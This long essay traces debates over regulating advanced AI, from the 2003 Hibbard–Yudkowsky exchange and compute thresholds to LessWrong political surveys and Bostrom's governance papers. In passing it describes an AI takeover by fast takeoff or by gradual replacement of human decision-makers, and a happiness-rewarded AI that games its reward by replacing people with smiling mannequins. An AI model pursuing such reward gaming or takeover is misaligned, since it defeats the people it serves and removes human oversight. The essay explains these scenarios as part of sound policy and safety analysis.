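| Giving an AI a morality is easy, and people can understand the result. | He never said that building a safe AI is easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | The public already expects them to do this for nuclear power. |
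| Officials can identify features of a design over which society and the developer have opposed interests, and this conflict matters more than the developer's greater competence. | An AI built to maximise profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

The first four assumptions are about how AI works. The other two involve officials, but the dispute over them was still about whether anyone could identify an AI's dangers from its design. Yudkowsky said he disagreed with all six "due to a different model of AI". He was worried about AIs that "go FOOM", his term for a fast takeoff. He conceded, as a committed libertarian would be unlikely to, that he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if powerful organisations merely owned programs with large social effects and officials could understand what was at stake.

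Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the same lists, also thought the main disagreement was over the speed of takeoff. He wrote that if AI arrived gradually, regulation and careful peer review might be relevant. Hibbard replied on 26 May and agreed that timing was important. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to follow years or decades after them. He also accepted much of the institute's case. He thought prohibiting AI was technically impossible and regulating the research of 2003 would be "counter-productive". He wanted regulation to begin once machines showed real intelligence, when a frightened public would insist on it anyway.

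Hibbard rejected the objection that rules would slow only the projects that obeyed them. He argued that outlaws would have to hide their computers, staff and network connections, while law-abiding projects could draw on the resources of large companies and a federal budget of $2.3 trillion. He called foreign countries without rules "a disturbing problem", but hoped that dictatorships would go on disappearing and that democracies, being richer, would develop the technology first.

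### Hibbard's draft regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky issued a challenge that he said every advocate of AI regulation had so far failed to meet: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe singularity. Hibbard replied three days later, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement.

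His rule applied to any machine that could learn, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time, and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine had to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value, the signal that tells a learning system which behaviour to repeat. Experts on human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the signal. Hibbard guessed that N should be about 10^15, a million times the speed Yudkowsky had given for a single chip in 2001. He thought this would leave most ordinary computing unregulated without letting an intelligence much greater than a human's escape the rule. Harmless programs that needed more speed could be exempted on application, subject to inspection, and courts would settle disputes.

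Hibbard proposed two ways to enforce this, one stricter than the other. Under the stricter one, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. He compared it to the Manhattan Project. It would have contractors, competing designs and enough money to draw talented people away from illegal work. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the review of every design.

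He proposed finding illegal projects through their hardware, because chips were widespread but came from few factories. Manufacturers could build a detector into every chip with a speed above N divided by 1,000 or 10,000. These chips would stop working if someone linked enough of them together on a single problem without an inspection certificate. He took the idea from a scheme he opposed for putting copyright protection into chips. Or the government could ban open sales of the fastest chips and allow them only in certified, inspected server centres. Home users would still have chips of up to 10^12 operations per second, which he considered plenty for pictures and sound.

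Police could also recruit informers, because an ambitious project needs many people, who quarrel and take bribes. Internationally, treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit, and new bodies similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

The looser version kept all of this but let the government license private projects alongside its own. Each licensed project would have inspectors embedded in its design team, and the designers would have to convince them that the design complied. Hibbard also wrote that the plan could fail if Saddam Hussein bought a million PlayStation 2 consoles, if a new kind of computer let anyone with $100 million buy 10^30 operations per second, or if someone achieved human-level intelligence with only 10^11.

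Yudkowsky attacked the goal in the rule. In a reply that Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky said that a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy faces could satisfy it. The AI would appear to work until it was powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard thought an intelligent machine would learn that happiness involves family, freedom and useful work, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because a better model of what makes people happy does not change what the system is rewarded for.

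He did not show that inspectors would fail to find the chips, and the inspection half of the plan has held up better. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a regime called "AI Oversight", under which the US government would track and license the hardware for the most advanced AI and license the creation and release of such systems. The resemblance is close, but no distinctive phrase or shared author suggests that anyone took it from Hibbard.

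The argument ended with a political disagreement about democracy, which no forecast of takeoff speed would have settled. Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty. In a note he added to his critique, Hibbard complained of the institute's "contempt for the democratic process" and compared it to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s.

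Even so, in the preface to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) described his own political instincts as "somewhat libertarian" and the AI design he was proposing as "collectivist and intrusive". He feared that under a libertarian arrangement, in which each person or group had a private AI, the systems would compete in ways that endangered people and safety rules would be hard to enforce. He also saw a danger in a single system, which would have absolute power over humanity. By then he listed MIRI, the institute he had criticised, as one of his affiliations.

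### 10^15 per second and 10^26 in total

Several American laws now apply to AI models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The figure looks vastly larger than Hibbard's, but the units differ. His limit is a rate, like a car's speed, and the modern one is a total, like the distance on its odometer. A machine running exactly at Hibbard's limit would reach the modern threshold after

10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations per second = 10^11 seconds,

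or about 3,200 years. To get there in 100 days, a developer needs roughly 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, nearly 12,000 times what Hibbard would have allowed without supervision.

A rate limit applies as soon as someone switches on a fast enough computer, even before any training, and the authorities can enforce it by controlling chips and buildings. A limit on total computation depends on the work done, so it covers a slower computer that runs for long enough but not a very fast one that runs for only an hour. To enforce it, officials need to know what a developer did over weeks or months, which usually means relying on the developer's records. The two limits also address different fears. Hibbard wanted to stop anyone from owning an unsupervised machine that could think faster or better than people, while the total computation used in training is a rough guide to how capable a finished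 model will be.

Both measures go out of date, rates because hardware improves and totals because developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the low precision developers use for training, so a single chip would now reach Hibbard's limit. His allowance for home users would rule out an ordinary games console. A total for training also leaves out the computing a model uses after training, which can add a good deal to its abilities.

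### The 2001 arguments in hindsight

Yudkowsky's confidence in the leading researchers has held up worst. Many of the most able people did join the leading projects, but largely because companies could pay for the computers, and Hibbard's picture of billion-dollar machines in the hands of wealthy organisations was much closer to what happened. The institute was slow to see this. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) still suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would need new insight. Yudkowsky had considered the alternative in 2001, when he wrote that if money came to matter more than the researchers' intelligence, safety would depend on how widely the field accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. The field has no such theory, and by 2023 he was asking governments to shut down the largest training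 runs.

The best evidence for his warning about committees is Hibbard's own 2003 draft rule, which would have written one theory of AI values into law. In June 2006 Hibbard explained that he had proposed in 2004 that an AI should keep relearning what human happiness looks like, because a fixed definition was less safe in a changing world. Two days later Hibbard (2006) repudiated "supervised learning of hard-wired values", the technical core of the 2003 rule. If Congress had passed the rule, developers would have had to use a design that Hibbard had abandoned.

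Yudkowsky might have done no better as a legislator. He told Hibbard that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture as "invariably fatal". Every leading developer now uses some form of reinforcement learning, and people still disagree about how dangerous that is. Lawmakers have so far avoided writing such technical judgments into law. California's 2025 law, for example, requires large developers to publish their own safety plans and does not specify what goals an AI should have.

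Yudkowsky's argument about courts is still correct as he worded it, since nobody knows a test that would prove an AI safe. But he asked for a law that guaranteed success, and laws on aircraft and reactors do not guarantee it either. A court can establish how many operations a training run used, or whether a company reported an accident. These facts are only indirect evidence of whether the AI is safe, but they may still be worth establishing.

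It is harder to judge whether politics would have corrupted the research, because no legislature has adopted an official theory of Friendliness. Commerce has restricted the free exchange of ideas anyway. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's design and the amount of computing used, and gave competition as one of its reasons. Yudkowsky had worried that a committee would harm open inquiry, but he had much less to say about the effects of a market.

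No major government has banned advanced AI, so the claim that a ban would leave the field to those who ignored it remains untested. One of its premises, that a lone hacker could catch up with the leading projects, has failed so far because those projects need data centres full of specialised chips. The argument is much stronger for rival states, which can build their own data centres. The evidence from Yudkowsky's test case, nuclear weapons, is also more mixed than he suggested. The world has not given them up, but only nine countries have them, far fewer than could have built them. Similar partial control of AI might be worth a lot if the danger grows with the number of projects, as he thought it did.

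Selective support spread the idea of AI risk, but the institute never built its Friendly AI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later debate on the Alignment Forum, one participant still expected a "CERN for AI", a democratic and bureaucratic international project, to do no better than the institute of 2010 would have done and "probably much worse". The same participant thought that whoever built such an AI would probably put the whole world at risk against most people's wishes.

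### When a political strategy could work

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, published in December 2005, Hibbard (2005) called the institute's newer theory an improvement but complained that it still discounted politics before the singularity. The following May, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and have it "take over the world before governments have time to react". This was a fair question to put to Yudkowsky, who had expected a Sysop. If that was not the plan, Hibbard asked, how would anyone enforce a friendly design without government?

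By then Yudkowsky was drafting a replacement for *Creating Friendly AI* as the standard introduction to the subject. It appeared as a chapter in Oxford University Press's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, titled "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one group defects, and he thought halting a technology usually required a unanimous strategy. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along, as when a legislature passes a law. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

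He now described when regulation would make sense. A majoritarian strategy for AI could work if no single AI was able to cause a global catastrophe and the Friendly ones could keep the others in check, as law-abiding citizens do with criminals. Legislation might then require researchers to report their Friendliness strategies publicly, or penalise those whose AIs caused damage. It would not prevent every mistake, but it might be enough. In 2001 he had thought Congress could produce only unworkable rules. Some legislatures later required something close to the public reporting he described.

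He did not think these conditions would hold. He considered sharp jumps in intelligence likely, so the first AI to cross some threshold might determine the outcome alone. In that case somebody had to get Friendliness right on the first attempt, and a law that made most AIs safe would not help. Political movements also took decades, and he warned that few succeeded, though those were the ones history books covered. Raising a hundred million dollars was hard, but "vastly easier" than achieving global political change. If the jumps did not come, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly.

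The institute's language on treaties softened too. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that the benefits of AI, and the advantage it would give whoever had it, would make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce". Their main approach was still to promote Friendly AI, but they also wanted research on international cooperation and on how to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

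Three years later Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the institute, recommended regulation. He and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013) covered social measures, outside constraints on an AI's behaviour and designs that would make it safe from within. The journal version, published in December 2014, listed regulation among the most promising measures for the medium term, along with merging people with machines, confining an AGI, building "oracles" that only answer questions, and giving AIs deliberate weaknesses in their motivation. Regulation comes first, but the list follows the order of the paper's sections and is not a ranking. For the long term, Sotala and Yampolskiy put more hope in technical work, such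 as AIs that learn human values.

They also described two routes to catastrophe. One was the sudden jump that Yudkowsky expected. In the other, AIs gradually take over jobs and decisions because they are cheaper and better, until people can no longer replace them. A legislature would have years to respond to the second route.

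## LessWrong's politics: surveys, donors and the norm against political argument, 2006–2025

Yudkowsky found most of his readers through two blogs. He and the economist Robin Hanson began writing Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and LessWrong split off from it in early 2009. LessWrong's members have surveyed themselves many times since then, which makes it possible to estimate how many were libertarians.

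### How many were libertarians

Scott Alexander, who later became known for the blog Slate Star Codex, ran the first LessWrong survey in spring 2009. *Survey Results* (Alexander, 2009) reported that 166 people took part and 138 gave a readable answer about their politics. Libertarians were the largest group, with 62 people, followed by 53 liberals, 17 socialists and six conservatives.

| Survey | Respondents | Libertarians | 95% margin (points) | Labels on offer |
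|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 62 of 138 (44.9%) | ±8.3 | Libertarian, liberal, socialist, conservative, communist |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 352 of 1,090 (32.3%) | ±2.8 | The same five, with examples |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 25.2% | ±2.2 | "Social democratic" in place of "socialist" |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 190 of 1,515 (12.5%), or 435 (28.7%) with left-libertarians | ±1.7 or ±2.3 | Fourteen, including left-libertarian, pragmatist and futarchist |
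| 2022 | 186 | 56 of 165 (33.9%) | ±7.2 | Nine, plus write-in answers |
| 2023 | 558 | 124 of 493 (25.2%) | ±3.8 | Eleven |
| 2024 | 279 | 71 of 258 (27.5%) | ±5.4 | Eleven |

The margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the libertarian share and n is the number of answers. For 2009 it is 1.96 × √(0.449 × 0.551 ÷ 138), or 8.3 percentage points. If the 138 respondents had been a random sample, the true share would probably have been between 37% and 53%. The same calculation gives 27% to 41% for 2022 and 21% to 29% for 2023. The real uncertainty is larger because the respondents were volunteers who happened to see a post.

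The 20-point fall between 2009 and 2023 is too big to be chance, since its margin of error is about nine points. The 8.8-point fall between 2022 and 2023 is much less certain, with a margin of 8.2. Those last two surveys also opened only about ten months apart. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of posts, dates the opening of the "2022" survey to 30 January 2023 and the next one to December 2023. One member in eleven is unlikely to have given up libertarianism in that time, so a different mix of people probably answered.

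The earlier group did hold more libertarian views on economics. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape (2023), the pseudonymous organiser, reported an average answer of 2.7 on taxes, on a scale from 1 (lower) to 5 (higher), down from 3.14 in 2014. Answers on the minimum wage fell by a similar amount, from 3.21 to 2.8. Yet the same people were fairly keen on a basic income, scoring it 3.7 out of 5 on average.

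The labels also affected the results. One libertarian socialist said they chose "socialist" in the 2011 survey because its examples made it clear that "libertarian" meant the American, pro-market kind. In 2016, left-libertarians outnumbered plain libertarians, so counting both groups more than doubles the community's libertarian share. Those figures come from a table of charitable donations in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, and the table covers only about half of that year's respondents.

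The libertarian share seems to have fallen from nearly half in 2009 to about a third in 2011, and to have stayed mostly between a quarter and 30% since 2014. That is still high compared with the American public. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 11% of Americans called themselves libertarian and knew what the word meant. LessWrong closed another census in January 2026 but had listed no results in its index by June.

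Few of these libertarians belonged to the Libertarian Party. Of the 923 Americans who answered a question about party registration in 2016, 26 were registered as Libertarians and 358 as Democrats.

One member used 822 responses from the 2011 survey to check whether the most involved members were the most libertarian. The member scored involvement by combining karma (points that other users award for posts and comments), how many of Yudkowsky's essays a person had read, and time in the community. People with higher scores were more often libertarian and less often socialist. But nearly all of this link came from time in the community, and it was not statistically significant when the score included only karma and reading. So there is little sign that the site turned its keenest readers into libertarians. The member attributed the link to old-timers having come from Overcoming Bias, a fairly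 libertarian blog, and to later arrivals including more people from outside America.

### Safety researchers and effective altruists

LessWrong's readers are not the same group as AI safety researchers. In the 2024 survey, 123 of the 260 people who answered the question said they did not belong to the AI alignment community, and only about 15% of respondents worked or studied in AI.

In 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. About 55% of the researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves progressive to some extent. Four researchers and two effective altruists were conservative. In the effective altruists' own survey that year, 7.3% of respondents were libertarian and 70% were on the left.

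AE Studio also gave each person a "liberty" score for how much they value individual freedom, the right to personal wealth and resistance to excessive government control. Scores in both groups were spread around the middle of the scale, but researchers scored significantly higher than effective altruists. Even so, roughly two-thirds of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

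When the company trained a statistical model to predict that view from people's personality and moral scores, the liberty score was the most useful single input. The company did not report the direction of the effect, so the result does not show whether people who valued liberty more were less willing to slow AI, though that seems a natural guess. The question also did not specify who would enforce a slowdown, and researchers might have answered differently if it had specified a government.

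### The same share, a different view of regulation

The libertarian share was 25.2% in both 2014 and 2023. Over the same period, many in the community went from doubting that governments could help to asking them to act, and people argued about this on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 and 2023. The 2014 survey had no question about AI regulation, so the evidence for the earlier opinion is what people wrote. The published results also do not show whether libertarians and socialists reached different conclusions about AI.

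Part of the explanation is that if only a quarter of a community is libertarian, a large majority can favor regulation without any of them. The libertarians of 2023 were also largely different people from those of 2014. Of the 525 people who said in 2023 how long they had been in the community, 290 had found it within the past five years, and almost two-thirds of respondents said they had never taken an earlier survey.

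Forecasts changed much more than political labels did. Most of the surveys asked for the year by which the singularity had a 50% chance of having happened. The median answer was 2080 in the 2011 and 2016 surveys, about 2043 in the early 2023 survey and 2040 in the 2024 survey. The median respondent therefore expected it in about 69 years in 2011 and in about 16 years in 2024. Changing forecasts are a more likely explanation for people's changed views on regulation than a political conversion, though the surveys don't prove it. A libertarian who thinks a machine might kill everyone within 20 years can treat AI as an exception to their usual opposition to regulation, much as most libertarians accept laws against murder.

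Two small polls from 2025 show what kind of government action members would accept. In one, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, Denkenberger (2025) posted a list of policies on LessWrong for readers to agree or disagree with, and about 30 people voted. An immediate global pause had the strongest support. Voters also strongly supported heavy regulation to make progress very slow, and a pause after a major disaster or if AI greatly sped up its own development. Support for a pause by one country alone was close to zero, and voters strongly opposed never building AGI.

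In a parallel poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 39 people placed themselves on a single scale. Ten wanted some form of AI pause now, eight wanted a pause if a particular event occurred, and five wanted nobody ever to build AGI. Another 12 preferred some other regulation, two were neutral, and two wanted to speed up AI at a safety-minded American company. The most permissive voter at one stage of the poll supported laissez-faire only as a temporary policy and expected to want liability rules once AI became more capable.

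With samples this small, a percentage could be off by 16 to 18 points even if the voters had been randomly selected, and people who care about a pause are more likely to vote in a poll about one. Even so, the voters distinguished between a global pause and a national one. They still accepted the enforcement argument, that bans push work to other places, and used it to decide how many countries a ban had to cover.

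### Overcoming Bias and the George Mason economists

Hanson teaches at George Mason University in Virginia, whose economists are known for free-market views and public choice theory. His colleague Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that people hold mistaken beliefs about economics because one vote almost never decides an election, so the mistake does the voter no harm. Two other colleagues, Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, write the blog Marginal Revolution. Hanson proposed "futarchy", in which voters would choose society's goals and betting markets would pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In the 2016 donations table, 31 people called themselves futarchists.

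Few readers came to LessWrong directly from the other economists. In 2011, 134 people named the blog through which they had found LessWrong. Only six named Marginal Revolution, while eighteen named Common Sense Atheism. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction by Yudkowsky, had brought in 196 people. Any influence the George Mason economists had on the community probably came mostly through Hanson's posts. Alexander roughly estimated that the average respondent in 2009 had read about half of Overcoming Bias, and slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's.

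Of the 114 people who had an opinion on the singularity in 2009, 85 preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's. Yudkowsky expected a fast AI takeoff, while Hanson expected many competing organisations to improve AI more gradually. In a 2009 post, "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson argued that it mattered more that future robots respect the same laws and property rights as people than that they share human values.

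Yudkowsky thought legislation might work if AI improved gradually. Hanson expected gradual improvement but was still arguing against a slowdown in 2023, so a belief in fast takeoff cannot explain his position. His politics may not be the whole explanation either, because he also thought the danger was smaller than Yudkowsky did.

### "Politics Is the Mind-Killer"

In February 2007 Yudkowsky published "Politics Is the Mind-Killer" on Overcoming Bias. He argued that people evolved in small groups where being on the losing side of a political dispute could get them killed, and that they therefore treat arguments as soldiers. In his account, once people choose a side, they defend every argument for it, because admitting that one is bad feels like betraying an ally.

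He advised writers not to illustrate a point about reasoning with current politics if another example would do. He complained about a standard problem in AI research that asked whether Richard Nixon, as both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. He thought the example would annoy Republican students and distract everyone else. For a point about politics itself, he suggested using Louis XVI. He also wrote that he did not want the blog to be apolitical, and that politics was an important subject for individuals to think about rationally.

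The title became a slogan on LessWrong, where members used it to discourage political argument in general. In 2014 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, proposed saying "politics is hard mode" instead. He thought the original phrase insulted people who cared about politics and made political discussion sound hopeless, when it was a difficult skill people could practise.

The norm against political argument may have left the founders' libertarian assumptions about the state unchallenged, since challenging them would have meant starting a political argument. It may also have kept members from learning how legislation works. But it probably helped socialists and libertarians stay on the same site, where they could discuss AI without first having to agree on taxes.

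Survey evidence suggests that the norm restrained political argument more than interest in politics. In the 2016 survey, 907 of 1,692 people rated their interest in politics at four or five out of five. About 69% had voted in their country's last major election, compared with a turnout of 55% in the United States. The norm also did not keep AI policy off the site, where users discussed it in 2013. A blog post was probably not the reason the community entered politics late, since few officials would have listened to the community earlier.

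LessWrong members gave more money to AI research than to political campaigns. About 100 respondents to the 2016 survey had given a total of $141,793 to MIRI in the previous year, and about 105 had given a total of $38,444 to campaigns. One of MIRI's early donors gave much more than all of these members together.

### Peter Thiel's money

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, provided $100,000 in matching funds for a Singularity Institute donation drive in 2006. The next year he supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund. In its list of largest contributors, MIRI eventually credited his foundation with about $1.6 million.

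Thiel was much more hostile to the state than the typical LessWrong reader. In 2008 he gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build floating communities outside the control of existing governments. Patri Friedman headed the institute. His father, David, wrote *The Machinery of Freedom*, one of the books Max More had recommended to Extropians. In "The Education of a Libertarian" (2009), Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He hoped technology would provide an escape from politics, and he ended by saying that the world's fate might depend on one person who built "the machinery of freedom". The distinctive phrase is good evidence that he knew David Friedman's book.

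Some respondents to LessWrong's 2012 survey linked the site to libertarian politics, perhaps as a joke. Asked to describe LessWrong, one called it a "sinister instrument of billionaire Peter Thiel". Another called it the new thing for people who would once have been "Randian Objectivists", followers of the novelist Ayn Rand. In 2016, only ten of the 1,515 people in the donations table called themselves Objectivists.

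There is little sign that Thiel's money shaped the institute's view of government. Yudkowsky had made his case against regulation by 2001, five years before Thiel's first gift. From 2010 the institute grew more open to international cooperation and regulation in its publications, although Thiel, its largest early donor, was a libertarian. His money did help keep the institute open, which may have helped Yudkowsky's arguments last longer. Thiel later became less important as a donor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million, more than twice Thiel's total. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major donor to the Democratic Party.

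Thiel eventually turned against the AI safety movement. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, which The Washington Post reported from recordings, he said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science. He gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. In a version of the concentration argument, he feared that people frightened of catastrophe would accept a world government that promised them safety, and that this government would be a tyranny.

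Thiel also had commercial reasons to oppose limits on AI, since his venture fund invests in AI companies. But his fear of world government fits what he wrote in 2009, before he had as much money at stake in AI. His distrust of the state has never stopped him from working with it, as Palantir sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Yudkowsky, who was calling for an international halt by 2025, had changed his mind about government far more than Thiel had.

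### Muehlhauser's question about elites

In May 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, asked on LessWrong whether the world's elites would handle the creation of AI "just fine" without special efforts by people like Yudkowsky. He was worried partly because he thought elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly. He also noted that intelligent people often said unreasonable things about AI safety, and that AI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

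He then set out a hopeful argument that he said he did not endorse. Progress in fields such as speech recognition and computer vision had mostly been smooth, so there would probably be visible signs before AI reached human level. Elites had acted on visible risks before, for instance by funding searches for dangerous asteroids. They also had a stronger selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster than climate change, because the AI disaster would kill them too.

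None of this depended on a theory of what government was for. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that he wanted to see Congress understand the problem before anyone relied on it. Muehlhauser treated the same doubt as a question that historical evidence might help answer. MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had dealt with earlier events that resembled the arrival of AGI in some respects, and published his initial findings and their correspondence that September. A committed libertarian would hardly have needed such comparisons, which could not settle the matter because no earlier event was very much like AGI.

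Muehlhauser later moved to Open Philanthropy, where he worked on grants for AI policy. In April 2023 he published twelve tentative ideas for the American government. They included tracking advanced chips and requiring licenses both for large clusters of those chips and for developing the most capable models. Hibbard had proposed something close to this to Yudkowsky twenty years earlier.

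## The Oxford case for stronger government and the decentralised replies

While Muehlhauser was asking whether elites would cope with AI, a group at the University of Oxford was starting to work out what they would need to do so. Nick Bostrom, who had posted to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005. Like Yudkowsky, he took a fast takeoff seriously, but he came to think that governments might have to become much faster and stronger, whereas Yudkowsky had concluded that legislatures would be too slow to help.

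### *Superintelligence* and the policy paper

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom assumed governments would intervene in AI development. He expected a state to try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and thought a powerful state might go after foreign projects by theft, bribery or force. He was also less hostile to secrecy than Yudkowsky had been in 2000. In 2013 Bostrom had helped build a mathematical model of an AI race in which teams took more risks the more they knew about one another's progress. The race was also safer with fewer teams. He hoped developers would commit early to a "common good principle", under which superintelligence would serve all of humanity.

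In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018, first version 2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what governments should aim for if superintelligence were on its way. They tried not to choose an ideology. Instead, they asked what weight, f(X), a person should give an aim such as economic equality once such AI was close, if that person now gives it a weight of X. A libertarian and a social democrat would start from different values of X, but the same facts about AI might move both in the same direction. Few earlier writers on AI risk had tried so deliberately to separate a forecast from a political starting point.

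Several of the directions led towards a stronger state. If rival countries or companies were heading for a catastrophe because they could not coordinate, somebody had to be able to prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that this might require intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. They also wanted governments to be able to change constitutions quickly and impose global rules much faster than countries negotiate treaties. Their alternative was to slow AI down, which would give ordinary politics time to work.

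Yet they also wanted to keep power widely spread. They pointed out that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives, and warned that automated police could let a regime survive without public support. They did not explain how power would stay widely spread under an authority able to impose rules on the whole world quickly. Their answer to the knowledge argument was also incomplete. They wanted institutions whose decision-makers could follow a technical argument themselves instead of choosing between experts, but left the design of those institutions to later research.

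In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), the political scientist Allan Dafoe divided that research into the technical landscape, the politics of AI and the ideal form of governance. The dangers he listed included reinforced totalitarianism and an international race at the expense of safety, so he treated the state as a source of risk as well as a remedy.

### Funders and careers

The European Research Council, a European Union body, helped pay for Bostrom's work on governance. So did the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit whose first research grants came mostly from a $10 million gift by Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy awarded the FHI about £13 million in 2018. A commercial motive is hard to find here, since strict global controls would have restricted the technology companies that had made the private donors rich.

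People from this circle soon gained the access to officials that the Singularity Institute had lacked. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and later led RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government. Carrick Flynn also went to CSET, then ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary. Dafoe moved to Google DeepMind. Helen Toner, another CSET researcher, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of Oxford's governance centre, according to her profile in AI Frontiers.

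Bostrom thanked Matheny, Flynn, Dafoe and Toner for their comments on the paper that makes his best-known argument for stronger government. His thanks don't show that they agreed with it, and Toner later called it probably her least favorite paper on existential risk.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributed this to luck, because scientists draw as many balls as they can and cannot put any back.

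His main example was a world in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If a government banned nuclear physics, students would guess the reason and foreign scientists would rediscover the method. Banning the materials would be no easier. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew a bomb would be so difficult to build before doing the physics.

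Bostrom hypothesised that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states, and people have a wide range of motives. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

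| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Who causes the damage | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easily made nuclear bombs | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type-2a | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Powerful states with strong incentives to attack | Global governance |
| Type-2b | Much worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, with ordinary enforcement often enough |
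| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who coordinate well but misjudge the risk | More caution, if nobody less careful goes ahead |

The Extropians had discussed the Type-1 and Type-2a dangers in a nanotechnology thread in September 1999, but there is no sign that Bostrom took the idea from it. He mentioned AI mainly as a possible example of Type-2a, in which a leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

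### Preventive policing and global governance

Bostrom considered four ways to protect a vulnerable world. He thought stopping all invention was unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He preferred "differential technological development", a principle he had proposed in 2002 of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could buy time, but it would not be enough if attack had a lasting advantage over defence.

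Changing people's motives looked no better to Bostrom. He guessed that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the danger from them by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, so he treated each tenfold range as about equally likely to contain the number required. If that number could be anywhere from one to 10,000, there are four such ranges. Halving the number of willing attackers covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one range, so the danger falls by about 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5%.

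The remaining options were policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag sends continuous video and sound to AI programs, which alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. With the population and output figures in the policy paper by Bostrom and colleagues, the total is $1.06 trillion a year, which is 0.8% of world output adjusted for local prices and 1.3% at market exchange rates.

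The system would also bypass encryption, the cypherpunks' main tool. Bostrom noted that officials would not need to break it because they could watch people type.

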